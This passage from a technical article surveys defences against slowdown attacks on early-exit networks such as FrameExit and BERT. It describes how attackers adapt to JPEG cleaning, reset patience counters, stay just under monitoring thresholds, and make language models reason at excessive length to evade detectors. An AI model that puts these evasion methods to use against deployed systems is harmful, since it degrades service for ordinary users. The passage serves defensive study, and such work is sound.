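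FrameExit's two training stages would make a similar experiment easy. A designer could freeze the backbone and classifiers and train only the gates on altered videos, setting the target to "stop" wherever the classifier's loss was still low enough. The gates might then learn to ignore changes that affect only the gates. If a change also raised the classifier's loss too much, the target would be "continue", and the attack would still make the network process extra frames.

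### Cleaning the input

Altered text often contains correctable errors. Coalson and colleagues examined 100 of WAFFLE's most effective texts from one dataset and found that subject and verb no longer agreed in 84. They therefore asked ChatGPT to fix 50 altered texts from each of two datasets. After ChatGPT's corrections, the average exit moved from layer 11.5 to 7.5 on one dataset and from 9.6 to 7.1 on the other, and accuracy rose by 12 and 24 points. Grammarly's corrections left the average exit almost unchanged.

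With only 50 texts per dataset, these figures are rough. The defence also takes far too much computation for routine use, since a large conversational model would have to process every input to protect the computational savings of a BERT-sized model, which has about 110 million parameters.

For images, compression can clean the input with much less computation. DefQ, described by Gu and colleagues, identifies the spatial frequencies that DeepSloth alters and adjusts a camera's JPEG compression to discard them. It restored the share of images that exit early to at least 85% on three networks. Its designers expected it to work even against attackers who knew about it, but later tests of similar methods make that doubtful.

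Gu and colleagues tested twelve cleaning settings in their GateDrain experiments. Against an attacker who ignored the cleaning step, the best setting, strong JPEG compression, lowered the share of images sent to the cloud only from 99.9% to 85.6%. None of the twelve made any real difference against an attacker who accounted for them.

The attack is easy to adapt. JPEG compression rounds numbers, which leaves no useful gradient, so the attacker compresses the image as usual but computes the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. If the defence adds random noise or randomly resizes the image, the attacker averages the gradient over eight random versions of the image at each step.

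Cleaning also had some of the same effects as the attack. The strongest settings lowered the device model's accuracy on ordinary images by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points, because the model is less confident on degraded images.

A video service has some further options, none of them tested against attacks on exits:

- **Compression.** Many services already recompress uploads. This may remove faint changes by accident, but an attacker can optimise through it as with JPEG.
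- **Smoothing over time.** Averaging each sampled frame with its two neighbours would shrink a change of 8 out of 255 in that frame to 2.7. Against GateDrain's target, however, half a step was enough, and an attacker who alters the neighbours too loses nothing. Averaging also blurs motion and adds decoding.
- **Random frame order.** If an uploader hides a misleading still at one of ten sampled positions, it would come first only one time in ten. In the ablation by Ghodrati and colleagues, random order lowered FrameExit's mAP by 1.7 points. It offers no protection when every frame carries the change, and an uploader can resubmit a video until one run goes wrong.

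### The number of exits and the rule for taking them

Haque and Yang studied whether the placement of exits affects how often adversarial images cause wrong labels at those exits. They did not measure slowdown. On CIFAR-10, more than 45% of the adversarial images made on a different network failed to fool the first exit of a VGG-16. That exit comes after the second layer, earlier than in the other networks they tested, so they recommend an early first exit. On CIFAR-100, fewer than 30% of the images failed to fool the first exit of any network.

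They also recommend adding more exits and placing them close together. Neighbouring exits share most of their computation, so it is hard to fool one without fooling the next. Their own attack on the answers at the early exits succeeded on 81% of CIFAR-10 images with ResNet, whose exits they describe as sparse, but on 35% with VGG-16 and 11% with MobileNet, whose exits are denser.

I would not rely on this advice. The experiment compared three different architectures and never varied the number of exits in one network, and on CIFAR-100 the attack succeeded on 86% to 97% of images with all three. More exits did not prevent slowdowns either. On CIFAR-10, DeepSloth reduced efficacy to 0.01 for VGG-16, which has 14 exits, and to 0.06 for MSDNet, which has six.

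The evidence on the choice of exit rule is somewhat better. Coalson and colleagues compared entropy, patience and PastFuture, a rule that combines the outputs of earlier exits with predictions of later exits' outputs. They concluded that more complex rules are easier to slow down. On QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, the WAFFLE attack reduced efficacy from 0.35 to 0.10 with entropy, from 0.31 to 0.06 with patience and from 0.50 to 0.07 with PastFuture.

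The size of the original savings explains part of this pattern, since PastFuture saved the most before the attack. But the attack also removed a larger share of the savings under the complex rules, at 86% for PastFuture and 81% for patience, compared with 71% for entropy. The entropy rule also ran on a different model, BERT, while the other two ran on ALBERT.

Patience-based exit is vulnerable because its counter resets. With 12 layers and a patience of 6, an input exits at layer 7 if the first seven answers agree. If the answer changes once, at layer 7, the counter returns to zero and can reach only 5 by the last layer, so the model runs to the end. An attacker therefore needs only one well-placed disagreement, whereas defeating an entropy rule means preventing an exit at every exit point. FrameExit's gates also respond to disagreement, but they keep no counter, so a disagreement that closes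 one gate doesn't automatically close the later ones.

### Work budgets

A work budget sets a fixed cap on the computation that a single request, client or period of time may use, and it does not require recognising an attack. Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that an attacker can keep getting better at evading a detector, whereas the harm from a cap depends on where the operator sets it and is limited to legitimate inputs that exceed it.

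A cap limits the work of an expensive step only if it applies before that step. Lowering an object detector's limit on reported boxes from 300 to 10 cut the number of boxes under four attacks from 152–300 to 6–8. But the detector applies this limit after removing duplicate boxes, so it reduces the work of later steps and not necessarily the work of removing duplicates.

TrackShield, another defence in the survey, instead limits how many objects enter each matching stage of a tracker, with the limits set at the 99th percentile of normal counts. Against SlowTrack, the attack that floods a tracker with false objects, these limits alone cut tracking time from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds per frame. Adding measures that remove suspicious objects cut it to 6.3. The limits protect only the stages that come after them. In a test with a different tracker, an earlier step still took 10.85 of the 10.94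 seconds spent on tracking.

FrameExit's frame limit, T, is already a cap of the useful sort, because it applies before the backbone. Ghodrati and colleagues trained versions with four different limits on ActivityNet. The maximum in this table is T times the 4.12 GFLOPs that ResNet-50 needs per frame:

| T | mAP | Average GFLOPs | Maximum GFLOPs | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.2% | 13.0 | 16.5 | 1.3 times |
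| 8 | 74.3% | 22.4 | 33.0 | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 76.1% | 26.1 | 41.2 | 1.6 times |
| 16 | 76.1% | 35.1 | 65.9 | 1.9 times |

Reducing the limit from 16 frames to ten cuts worst-case computation by more than a third without reducing accuracy. Going from ten to eight cuts it by another fifth and lowers accuracy by 1.8 points. Going from eight to four halves the remaining computation but lowers accuracy by 8.1 points.

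The loss from a low T falls mainly on people whose videos show actions that need many frames to recognise, such as javelin throwing. T does not limit decoding, which happens before the backbone, so an operator needs separate limits on the length and resolution of uploads.

A limit per client should count frames rather than requests, because an attack on the exits raises the work per request without raising the number of requests. If each client has an allowance of at most 100 frames that refills at 5 frames a second, a client can use at most 100 + 5 × 60 = 400 frames in any one minute. That covers about 63 videos at FrameExit's usual 6.3 frames each, or 40 videos that each use ten frames. A limit of 63 requests a minute would treat ordinary users about the same but let an attacker use 630 frames.

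*Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, describes cut-offs on energy or latency that end processing with an error. When an allowance runs out, an early-exit network can return its latest answer instead. Stopping FrameExit after four frames of every video gave an mAP of 67.5%, compared with 77.3% for all ten. Clients with difficult videos would receive these less accurate answers more often, even if they were not attacking the system.

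GateDrain's admission control showed that an attacker can get around per-account caps by using many accounts, and that a cap on all clients together also shuts out ordinary users. Capping each stage separately isn't enough either, because an attacker can stay within every cap and still overload the whole system.

### Monitoring the exits

Hong and colleagues suggest, but did not test, flagging users whose inputs continue past the early exits more often than normal inputs do. This adds almost no computation and keeps all the computation saved by early exits until the operator acts on an alarm.

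This defence can miss attackers and flag honest clients. Suppose a fifth of ordinary videos need a full run of ten frames, and the operator flags any client with at least 19 such videos in a batch of 50. If videos are independent, about one ordinary client in 400 would trigger the alarm by chance in each batch. An attacker who sends only full-run videos triggers it at the nineteenth. An attacker who stops at 18 per batch never triggers it, yet still raises the share of full runs from 20% to 36%. An athletics club that uploads only javelin throws could trigger it in every batch.

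ReasoningBomb, a related attack that makes language models write very long chains of reasoning, got past three kinds of detector at least 98.4% of the time, according to Gu and colleagues' survey. Exit counts may be harder to disguise than text, because the attacker can't add work without changing them. An operator should also watch for unusually early exits, to catch attacks that force FrameExit to stop too soon.

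### Fixed response times and spare capacity

Making every response take the same time removes the link between the stopping point and the delay. FrameExit could do this by processing all ten frames every time, or by stopping early and holding the answer until ten frames would have finished. These are the effects on ActivityNet with ResNet-50, using the timings that Ghodrati and colleagues published:

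| Policy | mAP | Average GFLOPs | Average time to answer | Increase an exit attack can cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop early, answer at once | 76.1% | 26.1 | 10.9 ms | 1.6 times |
| Stop early, hold the answer | 76.1% | 26.1 | 15.8 ms | 1.6 times |
| Always process ten frames | 77.3% | 41.2 | 15.8 ms | None |

Always processing ten frames turns FrameExit back into a static network. This prevents both the slowdown attack and the forced early stop, but loses all the savings from early exit. Holding the answer until a fixed time keeps the savings in computation and loses only the speed, which does not matter if a later stage waits for a fixed deadline anyway. It does not prevent a slowdown attack, because the backbone still does the extra work, even though the user notices no difference.

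Holding the answer does not hide everything either. Gu and colleagues note that memory access, caching and competition for hardware can make running times vary even when the number of operations is fixed. Someone with access to the same machine might also measure its power use or load. The random delays and random exits described earlier, which were proposed for image networks, reduce speed less but leave part of the signal detectable.

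A compromise is to release each answer at one of only two times, either the time needed to process five frames or the time needed for ten. This reduces the most that the timing of one response can reveal from log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, with ten possible times, to 1 bit. Videos that stop within five frames would still finish in half the full time.

Buying enough hardware to process ten frames per video protects availability but not privacy. The operator still saves electricity but no longer saves on equipment, a loss that is largest where the exits save the most computation. For the ActivityNet version, which needs about 1.6 times the average capacity, this seems better than adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered VGG-16's accuracy by about 17 points and still let an attack raise its computation by 1.7 times.

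A daily energy budget can help a battery-powered camera, but spare capacity does not. Suppose the camera records 1,000 clips a day and has energy for 6,300 frames, based on its usual average of 6.3 per clip. If an attack makes every clip use ten frames, the camera exhausts its budget after 630 clips. If it notices the higher use early in the day and lowers its limit to six frames, it can still process nearly all the clips. On unaltered ActivityNet videos, always stopping at six frames scored 74.0%.
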